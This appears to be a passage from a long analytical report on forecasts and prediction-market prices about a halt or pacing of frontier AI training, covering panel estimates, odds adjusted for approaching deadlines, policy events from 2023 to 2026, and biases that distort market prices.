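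The mean depends heavily on the longest delays, about which the panel disagreed most. In the following example, only the 19% chance of a delay of a year or more comes from the panel. If the other chances were 80% for at least one month, 30% for at least six months and 10% for at least two years, and delays beyond two years averaged three years, the median would be four months and the mean about eight. Changing the chance that a delay of one year reaches two to 17% would lower the mean to about seven months, and changing it to 80% would raise it to about nine.

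The calculation may also count some pacing twice. According to Oscar, the November predictions assume no more pacing than in the recent past, which included the suspensions of August and September. If some Swift forecasters included the effects of those suspensions in their estimates of the delay, the calculation adds those effects to dates that already reflect them. The error should be weeks at most, since the suspensions were short.

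A median also doesn't show how pacing changes the chance of later dates. As an illustration, Oscar suggests that someone might put the chance of no TED-AI by the end of 2028 at 20% without pacing and 40% with it. Pacing would then double the chance of having at least two more years, but the median would still fall before the end of 2028.

### If pacing depends on the timeline

The calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely whether TED-AI is one year away or ten. Oscar disagrees, saying that more time lets governments understand the situation and pass strong laws, while less time makes events more frightening and the case for pacing more urgent. Oscar expects the extra time for governments to matter more, and the split among the Swift forecasters over government mandates supports that view.

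Extending the four-year example shows how much the assumption matters. In the third row of the table below, the chance of a 24-month delay rises steadily from zero if TED-AI would otherwise arrive immediately to 40% if it would arrive in four years. In the last row, the chance falls as the time to TED-AI increases. The average delay across all timelines is eight months in every row except the first.

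| Assumption | Median moves back by | Chance of TED-AI within a year |
|---|---|---|
| No pacing | 0 months | 25% |
| Long delay equally likely on every timeline | 8 months | 13% |
| Long delay more likely on longer timelines | About 7 months | 16% |
| Long delay more likely on shorter timelines | About 9 months | 11% |

The median changes by only about a month either way. The chance of a very early arrival is more sensitive, because if governments need time to act, pacing has the least effect in the cases where TED-AI arrives soonest. The Swift forecast is therefore less reassuring for someone planning for the next year than the shift in the median suggests.

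The delays and the arrival dates also come from different groups. The Swift forecasters presumably estimated the chance of pacing with their own timelines in mind. If their timelines were longer than the AI Futures Project's, they assumed governments would have more time than the project expects, and the shift of seven to nine months is too large for the project's dates. For someone who expects TED-AI in 2027, the lower group's 25–30% may be a better guide to government mandates than the pooled figure.

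Generalist forecasters may be a better choice for estimating whether pacing will happen than for estimating the dates of AI advances. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than experts did. But Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who forecast AI capabilities well have a weaker record on politics, which will largely decide whether pacing happens.

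The arrival dates are themselves in dispute. Lifland and colleagues shortened their timelines mainly because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the acceleration. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the author with the shortest timelines, gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. By November, all the authors expected one in 2027. A company that reached this milestone, which comes before TED-AI, would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. METR's estimate therefore helped to move Kokotajlo's median by at least a year, more than the Swift panel's forecast of pacing moved the medians for TED-AI.

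Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's evidence is about automating AI research and does not show that TED-AI will soon follow. AI that excels at AI research might still need data from other fields that takes a long time to collect. If Tadepalli is right, governments have more time to act, and the Swift forecast might understate the eventual delay, particularly if the forecasters assumed that TED-AI would come soon.

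### Tournaments and standing panels

The Forecasting Research Institute has run the largest structured forecasting exercises on AI, but none appears to have produced odds of a halt. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in 2022. According to Hadshar, participants worked through four stages over four months, trying both to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. The AI questions covered catastrophes, the computation used in training and the arrival of advanced systems.

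The tournament did not ask about a halt, partly because of its timing. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT and almost five months before the pause letter. The median date for advanced AI was 2060 among superforecasters (range 2035 to 2120) and 2046 among experts. A decision to stop the leading AI companies would have seemed remote to most participants.

One team of forecasters noted that wars might halt AI progress, but that an arms race could speed it up. A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive should allow for such possibilities, including a deliberate halt. But because the forecast is a single date, readers can't tell how much of the delay a forecaster attributed to war, regulation or technical difficulty.

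The Forecasting Research Institute's later *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* came closer to policy. It tested whether disagreement about AI risk stemmed from different expectations about capabilities, policy and other developments before 2030. Superforecasters and experts, some sceptical about the risk and others concerned, each spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project. Their different expectations mostly did not explain the disagreement. Settling one of the most informative questions would have closed only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap over the chance of an AI catastrophe. The study measured how much short-term events would change people's minds about risk, not how likely a halt is.

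The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) would be a good place to ask about a halt. *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the survey could show whether their odds of a halt changed after a particular event, without the changes in participation that affect market prices.

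So far the panel's questions have covered related topics but not a halt on frontier AI training. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on the fourth wave, which covered AI's contribution to AI research, company valuations, hiring and data-centre construction. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the eighth wave the panel considered which factors would enable or block artificial general intelligence. Regulation could be one of the blocking factors, but its ranking would not give the probability of a law that stops training.

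Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the nearest equivalent, a question in the ninth wave about when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. Such a restriction would not be a halt. The Fable 5 directive of June 2026 came close to fitting the description, although it applied to models that Anthropic had already released.

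## How the odds moved after the 2023 letter, the 2025 statement and policy changes

People keep revising market prices and Metaculus' community predictions, so these can show whether forecasters are changing their minds, which a panel surveyed only once cannot. But a price can also fall for a year because the deadline is getting closer, while everybody's opinion of the companies and governments stays the same. Someone who considers a halt equally likely in every month should give it a lower chance of happening by 1 January when two months remain than when twelve do.

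### From a price to an annual rate

Suppose the risk of a halt is constant at *h* per year, so that the chance of one in any very short period is *h* times the length of that period. The chance of getting through *T* years without a halt is then e^(−*hT*), and the probability *p* of a halt before the deadline is 1 − e^(−*hT*). Solving for *h* gives the annual rate:

*h* = −ln(1 − *p*)/*T*

The annual chances in the earlier tables equal 1 − e^(−*h*), which is almost the same as the rate *h* when the risk is small. For example, a rate of 5% gives an annual chance of 4.9%.

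Under the constant-risk assumption, a contract's price should fall as its deadline approaches, even if nothing else changes. A contract priced at *p* with time *T* left should be at 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*T′*/*T*) when *T′* is left. For example, a contract at 20% with a year left should be at about 11% after six months and below 2% with a month left.

The longest series of readings is for Metaculus question 21270, on whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 1 January 2026 that it was stopping all training runs above some size. The dates of the readings are approximate, except for the last.

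| Date | Forecasters | Community prediction | Years left | Annual rate | Prediction if the rate had stayed at 4.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 82 | 5% | 1.2 | 4.3% | 5% |
| February 2025 | 83 | 3% | 0.85 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| End of June 2025 | 85 | 2.5% | 0.51 | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| 2 November 2025 | About 133 | 0.1% | 0.16 | 0.6% | 0.7% |

The community prediction halved between October 2024 and June 2025 because there were fewer months left in which a stop could happen. Forecasters gave a stop about the same chance per month in June as in October, and the annual rate rose slightly, from 4.3% to 5.0%.

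The dip in February is too small to mean much, because the middle half of Metaculus forecasts at that point ranged from 1% to 10%, or annual rates of 1.2% to 12%. The dates are also uncertain. If the 3% forecast is from mid-January, the annual rate was 3.2%. Only one forecaster joined between the 5% and 3% readings, so the 5% may date from the winter instead of October. At the start of January 2025, it would have corresponded to an annual rate of 5.1%.

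By November the forecast had fallen further than the shorter time remaining can explain, since a constant rate would have left it at 0.7% or a little more. It is hard to say how much further, because Metaculus apparently accepts no forecast below 0.1%. The median may have been at that minimum, in which case the typical forecaster put the risk at 0.6% a year or less. About 48 people had joined since June, and they may have been more sceptical than the 85 already there. Forecasters also had good reason to expect less risk in the remaining two months than in an average two months, because no company seemed to be preparing a stop.

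### Broader events and shorter deadlines

Kalshi's contract on stopping any AI research was at 10% on 3 June 2026, according to ClearMarket, with 212 days left. That is an annual rate of about 18%, more than three times the rate on the Metaculus question a year before. Kalshi's terms cover a stop to work on a single model, so the higher rate is not evidence that belief in a halt had tripled. Solflare had the same contract at 13% about five days later, an annual rate of 25%. With $4 of trades in a day, the gap between the best buy and sell offers could easily produce the difference between the two prices.

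If Kalshi's traders had believed in an 18% rate since the contract opened in December 2024, its starting price would have been about 31%. The price could therefore have fallen by two-thirds by June 2026 without any change in their beliefs. Something like this may have happened, since the price chart that Longterm Wiki saved in February 2026 has an axis that goes up to 40%, which suggests that the contract had once traded above 30%. But the only firm readings are the two from June.

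Looser rules raise the rate further. Manifold's question on large technology companies, which includes delayed product releases among the actions that count, was at 25% in May 2026, or about 46% a year, with only three traders. The odds of an "AI pause" appear to rise steeply between the Metaculus rate of June 2025 and these two rates from 2026, but differences in wording could account for the whole rise.

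Polymarket's October price cannot sensibly be converted to an annual rate. 24/7 Wall St. reported a 40% chance on 10 October 2026 that Anthropic would pause training by the end of the month. With 21 days left, the formula gives *h* = −ln(0.6)/0.0575, or 8.9 a year, which means a pause every 41 days on average. Anthropic had disclosed one suspension of training in the previous nine months, and traders who paid 40 cents are very unlikely to have expected eight or nine a year from then on.

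Traders must have thought those three weeks were unusual. Even Kalshi's June rate of 18%, which covers four companies, works out to only about 1% over three weeks. The other 39 points must come from something specific to October, such as OpenAI's second suspension shortly before. If the month then passed quietly, traders might reasonably have priced an identical contract for November at 5%, because a high price on a short contract usually reflects one decision expected in that period.

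### Which price changes the deadline explains

Six other pairs of dated prices allow the same check. The last column gives the price that the passing of time alone would have produced. Where only the month is known, the calculation uses the middle of the month, except for June 2025, where it uses the end.

| Question and deadline | Participation | Earlier price | Later price | Later price at a constant rate |
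|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold's copy of Metaculus 21270, 1 January 2026 | 57, then 59 traders | 12% (by 10 January 2025) | 4% (by 23 February 2025) | 11% |
| Metaculus 17104, joint commitment by three laboratories, 31 December 2025 | 58, then about 59 forecasters | 10% (June 2025) | 2.8% (26 October 2025) | 3.7% |
| The same question | About 59 forecasters | 2.8% (26 October 2025) | 0.5% (2 November 2025) | 2.5% |
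| Manifold, US–China agreement restricting frontier research, 1 January 2027 | At most 11 traders | 6% (March 2026) | 8% (May 2026) | 5% |
| Kalshi, federal AI law, 1 January 2027 | About $7,100 traded by June | 32% (March 2026) | 17% (3 June 2026) | 24% |
| Polymarket, federal AI safety bill, 31 December 2026 | 597 traders by June | 28% (May 2026) | 9% (3 June 2026) | 26% |

The approaching deadline explains most of the fall in the joint-commitment forecast between June and October 2025, and about half of the fall in Kalshi's price for a federal law. It explains very little of the other changes, but that doesn't prove that opinion changed. About $1,300 of trades took Polymarket's contract from 28% to 9%, so a single trader could have caused that drop.

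A question with a distant deadline is much better for detecting a change of mind, because its odds hardly fall as time passes. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development by EOY*, which runs to the end of 2033, was at 23% in March 2026 with nine traders. If the yearly chance of a moratorium stayed constant, the odds would still be 21% in early December. Odds of 35% or 10% after the events of that autumn would have been evidence that at least the nine traders had changed their minds, but the only known odds are from March.

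### The March 2023 letter

None of the known questions about a halt has a surviving price from both before and after 22 March 2023, so the letter's effect on the odds is unknown. Most of the questions were written after the letter came out. The creator of Manifold's market on US legal limits called the letter "recent" and used its demands in the market's rules. The Metaculus question about a joint commitment opened in May. By the time Metaculus published the results of its workshop with the Future of Life Institute, the letter had collected more than 25,000 signatures in five weeks. The letter plainly made forecasters more interested in a halt, but that does not show they thought one was more likely, because people also write questions about things they consider very unlikely.

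One market may have been open both before and after the 2023 letter. It would resolve Yes if OpenAI or DeepMind publicly said before the end of June 2023 that they intended to slow or delay some of their research. No price from that spring survives, but the comments on Manifold do. In the first months after the letter, one trader thought OpenAI had already made such a statement about GPT-4 but, when asked for a link, conceded that it probably wouldn't count because it concerned delaying a release, not training. The market's creator asked whether anyone knew of a qualifying statement and planned to resolve No otherwise.

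About 40 forecasters also predicted who would sign. Metaculus' *At the end of May 2023, will these individuals' signature be in* covered Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, and resolved No for all five. The early forecasts are missing, but we can estimate them roughly from the community's score of 82.5 on Metaculus' baseline scale, where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and always being certain of the right answer scores 100. A constant forecast of *q* for the correct answer scores 100 × (1 + log₂ *q*), so 82.5 corresponds to *q* = 89%, or about an 11% chance that a given leader would sign. It is unclear whether the score covers all five leaders or only one.

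That 11% is the nearest thing to a contemporary estimate of how receptive the companies were. It covers only the chance of a signature, though, and a company could have signed and kept training. Three of the five, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis, backed slower progress in September 2026, so forecasters considering joint action now start from a very different position.

The clearest price movement of that spring came in April, when Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) reported that a Manifold forecast dropped in response, and concluded that forecasters did not expect the break to be very long. Traders evidently reacted within days to news about a company's training plans. But Altman was describing OpenAI's schedule, and had not announced a stop for safety reasons. A company between two large runs can comply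 with a six-month pause for a while without changing its plans, so the odds of an early GPT-5 could drop in the same way whether the company was being cautious or wasn't ready.

Estimates made after the letter give a baseline for later years. The workshop put the chance of US limits on computation by 2027 at 15%, or about 4% a year. The trader gave higher odds, 15–20% for legal restrictions by January 2025. If that comment dates from April 2023, it implies roughly 10–13% a year, though a permit system would have counted as a restriction. Both estimates are weak evidence, since one comes from a panel of five or six and the other from a single person. Neither has a comparable estimate from February 2023, before the letter.

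### The US reporting threshold and its repeal

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is the policy change most likely to have moved the odds of a legal halt. Its reporting threshold was the kind of definition that Manifold's market on US restrictions required. The market was open at the time, but Manifold's surviving record gives the outcome and the traders' profits without any price from before or after the order.

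The order could have moved the price either way, and without prices there is no way to tell which it did. It gave officials a definition of a large training run and a list of the companies carrying them out, which would have made a later restriction easier to write. But the administration had just considered what to do about large runs and had required only paperwork. A trader could reasonably have taken that as a sign that nothing stronger was coming before the deadline, 14 months away.

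There is slightly more evidence on how the odds moved when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Manifold's copy of Metaculus 21270 was at 12% no later than 10 January, according to Manifold, and at 4% no later than 23 February. A related market on a voluntary pause by OpenAI before 2027 stayed at 16%. The copy had an earlier deadline, but the passing of time does not explain most of its fall, since six weeks should have lowered the price by about one point. The 12% could date from before January, but not from before September 2024, because it was listed beside a market about the model o1, which OpenAI announced that month. Even over that longer period, the passing of time would have lowered the price only to 8%.

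A change in traders' beliefs could explain the rest. In another market, the odds that OpenAI would commit by 2026 to delaying a model's release if outside evaluators thought it dangerous fell from 28% to 13% between the same two readings. The approaching deadline alone would have lowered them to about 25%, so traders may have become more doubtful that companies would restrain themselves. That wouldn't be evidence that the repeal had an effect, since it removed a duty to report and left companies as free as before to stop their own runs. One would expect a change in government policy to move the market on whether an international pause on large training runs will be in effect on 1 January 2028, but that market was at 5% in both readings. However, an unchanged price on Manifold may only mean that nobody traded.

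Another explanation fits at least as well: someone traded the price toward Metaculus' forecast, and nobody's view of the AI companies changed. Only two new traders joined the Manifold copy of the question between the readings, while total trading rose by almost 5,000 mana. The price ended at 4%, close to the 3% that forecasters gave the identical question on Metaculus. In 2023, Astral Codex Ten had quoted a forecaster's suggestion that an ambitious Manifold user should write a program to trade on Metaculus' predictions. Anyone using that strategy, with or without a program, would have sold at 12% and stopped near 3%.

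### The October 2025 statement

Two Metaculus questions were open when the Future of Life Institute published its statement on superintelligence on 22 October 2025, and neither forecast rose. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement committing* (2023) was at 10% around June, with the middle half of forecasts between 5% and 17%. It had fallen to 2.8% four days after the statement and to 0.5% a week later.

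At a constant annual rate, the 10% would have fallen to 3.7% by 26 October. The actual figure was slightly lower, so if the statement raised forecasters' estimates in its first four days, the effect was too small to see. Over the following week, the forecast lost 2.3 points, and the approaching deadline accounts for only about 0.3 of them. The annual rate fell from 16% to 3%, so some forecasters clearly lowered their estimates sharply.

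Why they did so in that week is unknown. The statement may have shown them how much support a prohibition could attract without a commitment from any company, when the question required commitments from three. They may also have been updating old forecasts, since forecasters often return to a neglected question as its deadline approaches. The community prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts, so a few updates can change it substantially. The question had gained only about one forecaster since June.

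The other question, Metaculus 21270, fell from 2.5% to 0.1% over the same four months, though the floor on forecasts makes the size of that fall hard to interpret. Both questions were also poor measures of the statement's effect, because they closed within ten weeks of it. The signatories wanted a prohibition that would last until scientists and the public were satisfied, which would take governments years to arrange. A forecaster could have thought the statement made a halt in the 2030s much more likely and still have lowered a forecast for December 2025.

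A forecast with a distant deadline would be a better measure, and one exists for a related event. In June 2025, Metaculus users gave a 16% chance that every frontier laboratory would be collaborating with at least one other on alignment or safety research on 1 January 2030. By 2 November, the forecast was 7%, apparently from 37 forecasters. The passage of time can't explain this drop, because the question concerns a fixed day more than four years away.

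Part of the fall may come from the word "every", because forecasters also raised their estimate of the number of frontier laboratories at the end of 2025 from 5.3 to 6 over the same period. If each laboratory had the same independent chance of collaborating, that increase would lower 16% to about 12%. The remaining five points look like a real loss of confidence in cooperation between the companies. But the forecast may have fallen at any time between June and November, and only the last eleven days came after the statement, so although the fall is good evidence of the mood in 2025, it is poor evidence of the statement's effect.

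### From June to September 2026

The known prices stop just before the summer of 2026, which brought more news about a halt than the previous three years combined. ClearMarket's readings are from 3 June and Solflare's is from about 8 June. The government ordered restrictions on access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June, employees of the frontier companies published their letter on pacing in July, and the first suspensions of training became public in August.

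Experts told Fortune (2026) that no single company could credibly slow down on its own, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. The laboratories therefore wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. A trader persuaded by this argument should have bought contracts on government action and sold contracts on a stop by one company. The second bet would have lost money if the exchange applied its literal rule, since OpenAI stopped some training by itself within a month of the July letter. The experts may still be right about longer stops, because a company would lose much less ground in two weeks than in six months.

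Amodei's essay calling for slower progress appeared on Saturday 12 September, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it within hours. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. Within the industry, Zuckerberg pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI* (2026).

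Meta's opposition should have affected some questions much more than others. It makes no difference to a contract that pays if any one of four other companies stops, and little to one that requires a commitment from any three laboratories. For a question that requires all leading developers to stop, it nearly rules out a yes unless a government forces Meta to stop. The endorsements were also for a slowdown, not a halt. The strongest wording came from OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who wrote a few days before the essay that the company would support international approaches to "determining when and how development should slow or stop". ABC News quoted the full sentence, which ends with slowing the advance of capabilities and doesn't promise to stop anything.

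No contract on a halt has a known price from both before and after 12 September. Polymarket's 40%, from four weeks after that date, is the earliest known price for its contract. It can't be compared directly with Kalshi's 13% in June, because the two contracts differ in the companies covered, the time allowed and probably the kind of stop that counts. Traders' beliefs very likely changed between June and October, since three suspensions had taken place and few people had expected any, but these prices can't be used to measure the change.

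Even a complete price history for Kalshi's contract would not have shown whether the essay changed the odds of a halt. After the August suspensions, the price depended mostly on whether the exchange would count them. The essay could have moved the price only by making another stop more likely, one that would clearly count.

### President Trump's remarks

On 14 September, two days after the essay, the Associated Press reported that President Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Even daily prices would barely separate the essay's effect on the odds from that of Trump's remark, and the known prices are months apart. In early November, according to Reuters, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported on 19 November that he opposed "any form of robust regulation".

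Traders in the contracts on federal AI laws had the most reason to react, because the president can veto a bill. The last known prices are from 3 June, 9% on Polymarket and 17% on Kalshi. Neither shows whether the odds moved, but the formula gives a benchmark for judging a later price. At a constant rate, Polymarket's 9% would have fallen to about 5% on 14 September and 2% on 19 November. A drop to 5% after the "hoax" remark could therefore have come from the shorter time left rather than from what the president said. A price of 5% in mid-November would have suggested that traders had raised their estimate of the rate, even though the price was lower than in June.

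Trump's softer tone might also have affected some contracts more than others. "Guardrails" could mean a rule on how companies use AI, which would satisfy the federal-law contracts without restricting training runs. A president who accepts guardrails but worries about falling behind China seems more likely to sign such a rule than to order a halt. The contracts with the loosest resolution criteria should therefore have gained the most, and a rise in their prices would have been weak evidence that a halt on frontier training had become more likely.

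### The talks between the United States and China

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Voice of America reported that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. None of this restricted training, but any treaty would require official contact.

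Manifold's market on a US–China agreement to restrict frontier research rose from 6% in March to 8% in May, even though its deadline of 1 January 2027 was getting closer. The implied annual rate rose from about 8% to 13%. The market had at most 11 traders, so one optimist could account for the rise, which came months too early to be a response to either meeting. At a constant annual rate, the price would have fallen from 8% to about 3% by the end of September and 1.5% by 20 November. Only prices above those levels would have suggested that the talks had made traders more hopeful, and no such prices are known.

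Questions with later deadlines should be more sensitive to diplomacy, because a dialogue that begins in 2026 could lead to a treaty years later. Metaculus' forecasts for a US–China treaty by 2030, 2035 and 2040 would be the best test of this, but the known figures are from October 2024, before the talks. Manifold's market on a shared safety benchmark had no traders, so it can't be used to measure the talks' effect either.

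Comparing Manifold's forecasts of an international halt can mislead because the questions cover different periods. In early 2025, Manifold users gave a 5% chance that an international pause on large training runs would be in effect at the start of 2028. In March 2026, they gave a 23% chance of an international moratorium before 2034. The second figure is more than four times the first, but its question allowed almost eight years rather than about three. The first question also excluded any pause that ended before 2028, such as one that began in 2026 and ended in 2027. If a pause, once started, always lasted until 2028, the 5% would mean about 1.8% a year, compared with 3.3% for the 23%. The second annual rate is less than twice the first, and the two rates come from small groups of traders answering different questions.

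## How far the numbers can be trusted

Even a question with clear rules can have a misleading price. Some errors are random, because only a handful of people set the price. Others raise the price of an unlikely event such as a halt, usually by a few percentage points, which is a large error when the price is only 5% or 10%.

### Thin trading

By February 2026, Kalshi's contract on stopping any AI research had drawn $27,258 in trades, according to Longterm Wiki. That is not small by Kalshi's standards. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts with at least $1,000 of trading each and found a median of $8,982. But many of those contracts were open for only a day, whereas the AI contract had been open for about 14 months, so its trading averaged about $65 a day. In contrast, by early November traders had put $319,365 into Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's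 IPO valuation be?*

A very small order can move the price of a thinly traded contract. On Kalshi and Polymarket, traders post offers to buy or sell, and the displayed price is often that of the last trade. If sellers are offering 50 Yes shares at 13 cents and the next offer is at 20 cents, someone who buys 51 shares spends $6.70 and moves the last traded price from 13% to 20%. The sums on Manifold can be even smaller. Its 25% price for a pause by a large technology company came from three people who had traded 120 mana in total, about $1.20 at the site's 2023 exchange rate.

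Traders have little reason to correct a wrong price when they can trade only a few shares. A trader who is sure that a 10% price should be 5% expects to gain 5 cents a share. If other traders will take only 200 shares, the total expected gain is $10, in return for reading the rules, following the news and waiting months for the money.

Reported trading volume can also overstate how many people disagree. *Are Prediction Markets Doomed to Fail?* (Burch, 2026) cites a Columbia University estimate that about a quarter of Polymarket's past volume was wash trading, in which traders in effect buy from themselves.

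### Money tied up until the deadline

Suppose a one-year halt contract pays a dollar per winning share, Yes shares cost 10 cents, No shares cost 90 cents, and a safe account earns 4% a year. Ninety cents in the account would grow to 93.6 cents, so a No share is the better investment only for someone who thinks the chance of a halt is below 6.4%. By the same reasoning, a Yes share is better only for someone who thinks the chance is above 10.4%. Anyone with an estimate between those figures would do better with the safe account, so the price of Yes can stay at 10 cents even if every trader thinks the chance of a halt is 7%.

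Fees widen that range. When a trader accepts an existing offer, Kalshi charges 7% × price × (1 − price) per share, which River Markets puts at 0.63 cents for a share costing 10 or 90 cents. Traders who post an offer and wait pay about a quarter as much. The table applies the full fee and the 4% interest rate to a one-year contract.

| Yes price | Return on No if there is no halt | No is worth buying if the chance of a halt is | Yes is worth buying if the chance is |
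|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 1.9% | Never | Above 2.2% |
| 5 cents | 4.9% | Below 0.9% | Above 5.5% |
| 10 cents | 10.3% | Below 5.7% | Above 11.1% |
| 20 cents | 23.3% | Below 15.6% | Above 22.0% |

When a contract on a halt trades at 2 cents with a year to run, a trader who is certain there will be no halt would earn more by leaving the money in the bank than by betting against one. A low price on such a contract is therefore closer to an upper limit on the probability sceptics give a halt than to an estimate of it. Kalshi also moves prices in whole cents, so no trade there can express a chance below 1%.

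Longer deadlines make the problem much worse. At 4% a year, money grows by about 36% in the nearly eight years between March 2026 and the deadline of Manifold's international moratorium question. Even if No were certain, buying it would beat that return only if the Yes price were above 26%, and the price was 23%. Mana earns no bank interest, but the same comparison applies to a user who can make 4% a year on other bets. The 23% could therefore have lasted even if all nine traders thought a moratorium was impossible, unless one of them expected to sell early at a profit.

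The problem is smaller if an exchange pays interest on the money behind a bet. Burch reports that Polymarket pays about 4%, which would leave a No buyer with few costs beyond fees and the risk of losing the bet.

There is also some evidence that tied-up money is not the main cause of overpricing. In some Polymarket events, traders can use the same cash to back several mutually exclusive outcomes, which makes it cheaper to sell an overpriced one. If tied-up money were the main cause, buyers of unlikely outcomes should lose less in those events. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) reports that they lost 26 cents per dollar there and 10 cents elsewhere. The comparison is between different events, so tied-up money may still have some effect.

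### Overpaying for long shots

Gamblers have long tended to pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones, a pattern economists call the favourite–longshot bias. Bürgi and colleagues found it on Kalshi, where people who bought shares at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money, even though the study used only prices from the last ten days of each contract, when the interest buyers forgo is negligible.

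The cheapest shares account for much of the 60% loss, so cutting every halt price by 60% would be a mistake. Bias may make up a larger proportion of lower prices. In the study's straight-line fit to the results for Yes shares, a buyer at a price of *P* cents made an average of 0.034 × *P* − 1.74 cents before fees. That is a loss of 1.4 cents on a 10-cent share and 1.6 cents on a 3-cent share, so a rough correction would turn 10% into 8.6% and 3% into 1.4%.

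Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe examined 588 million Polymarket trades made between November 2022 and March 2026. Shares costing less than 10 cents lost 19% of the money spent on them, though the estimate is imprecise. In politics, these shares lost 46%, or 16% if every contract counts equally. But when the researchers weighted every event equally, regardless of how many contracts it had, these shares gained 4% across the whole site. Events with many contracts, such as an election with a long list of candidates, had lowered the average.

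A halt contract is usually the only contract in its event, so the headline losses probably exaggerate its bias. In Kalshi's data, the fitted line for single-contract events implies an average loss of about 0.15 cents on a 10-cent Yes share, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Two studies also give reason to expect the bias in halt markets. Bartlett (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, analyzed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that people buy too much Yes in markets that mostly settle No. Halt contracts fit that description, and they let traders bet on a dramatic event for a few cents. Bürgi and colleagues could model Kalshi's prices accurately only when they assumed that traders slightly overestimate small probabilities.

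Heavier trading does not seem to remove the bias. On Polymarket, bets on long shots lost the most, 29%, in the contracts that had already been traded the most. Bürgi and colleagues suggest that professional investors stay away because the markets are too small and the bets too risky. Traders who posted offers and bought at 50 cents or more made an average of 2.6%, but the standard deviation of their returns was 33%.

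### One question at two prices

Metaculus 21270 and Manifold's copy of it had identical rules, so any difference between their odds must come from the forecasters or the way each site combines their opinions. Manifold's highest known odds were 12%, with 57 traders, in January 2025 or earlier. The fair comparison is with the 5% that 82 forecasters gave in October 2024 on Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing*, or the 3% that 83 gave in early 2025, which makes the gap 7 to 9 points. Metaculus' 2.5% from mid-2025 is too late for this comparison, because Manifold had already fallen to 4% by late February. The gap later narrowed to about one point.

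Much of the gap probably came from an old price that nobody had corrected. Manifold's page showed the same number of traders and total trading volume on 10 January as it had before the end of 2024. Trades worth roughly $50 at the 2023 rate then closed most of the gap.

The sites could also differ even if their users held the same range of views, because Metaculus reports a median and a market price behaves more like an average weighted by money. Suppose five people put the chance at 1%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 45%. Their median is 3%, and the middle half runs from 1% to 10%, as on Metaculus in early 2025. Their average is 12%. A few people who think a halt is much more likely than others do can therefore keep a market price high while hardly affecting a median.

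Even the average belief can be hard to recover from a price. Bürgi and colleagues describe a result by the economist Charles Manski for traders who each put all their money on whichever side looks better. If the price is *p*, their average belief can lie anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². At a price of 10%, the range is 1% to 19%. Real traders are usually more cautious, which brings the price closer to their average belief.

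Play money alone does not seem to make forecasts less accurate. Burch notes that NewsFutures, a play-money site, forecast the 2003–04 American football season as accurately as the real-money exchange TradeSports. But football games produce results every week, so users soon get their stakes back, while a question about a halt can tie up their stakes for years.

### Trading on inside knowledge

Employees of the AI companies will often know about a halt before anyone else, and they could trade on that knowledge. People with advance knowledge did so in a set of Manifold markets in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, was collecting signatures for a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On 20 May, ten days before the statement's release, a user who knew about it opened markets on whether another well-known statement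 on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

Traders without inside knowledge quickly lowered the May market from 50% to 10%, according to Manifold's account. One user's bets of about 300 mana, or $3, made the price jump, and others pushed it back. On 23 May, a trader who had seen the statement, the signatories and the release date told two others, and all three bought Yes heavily. Some insiders agreed not to buy above 55% so they could keep buying cheaply. Others filled the comments with jokes, which persuaded some users that the high price was a prank.

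One of the site's best forecasters was 95% sure that insiders were trading, but on the day before the release he put the chance at only 55%, bet on No and lost. The price was 59% when a signatory who had been refreshing the web page saw the statement appear and bought Yes until the price reached 92%.

The argument for allowing such trades is that everyone else can see the price. Several outsiders worked out a week or more in advance that a statement was coming. Astral Codex Ten argues that insider trading hurts other traders but should make prices more accurate, which is what matters to people who only want information. Bartlett also found that trades carry more information in markets about a single name than in broad ones. On this view, a contract on one laboratory's training runs could warn the public of a halt before the laboratory announced it.

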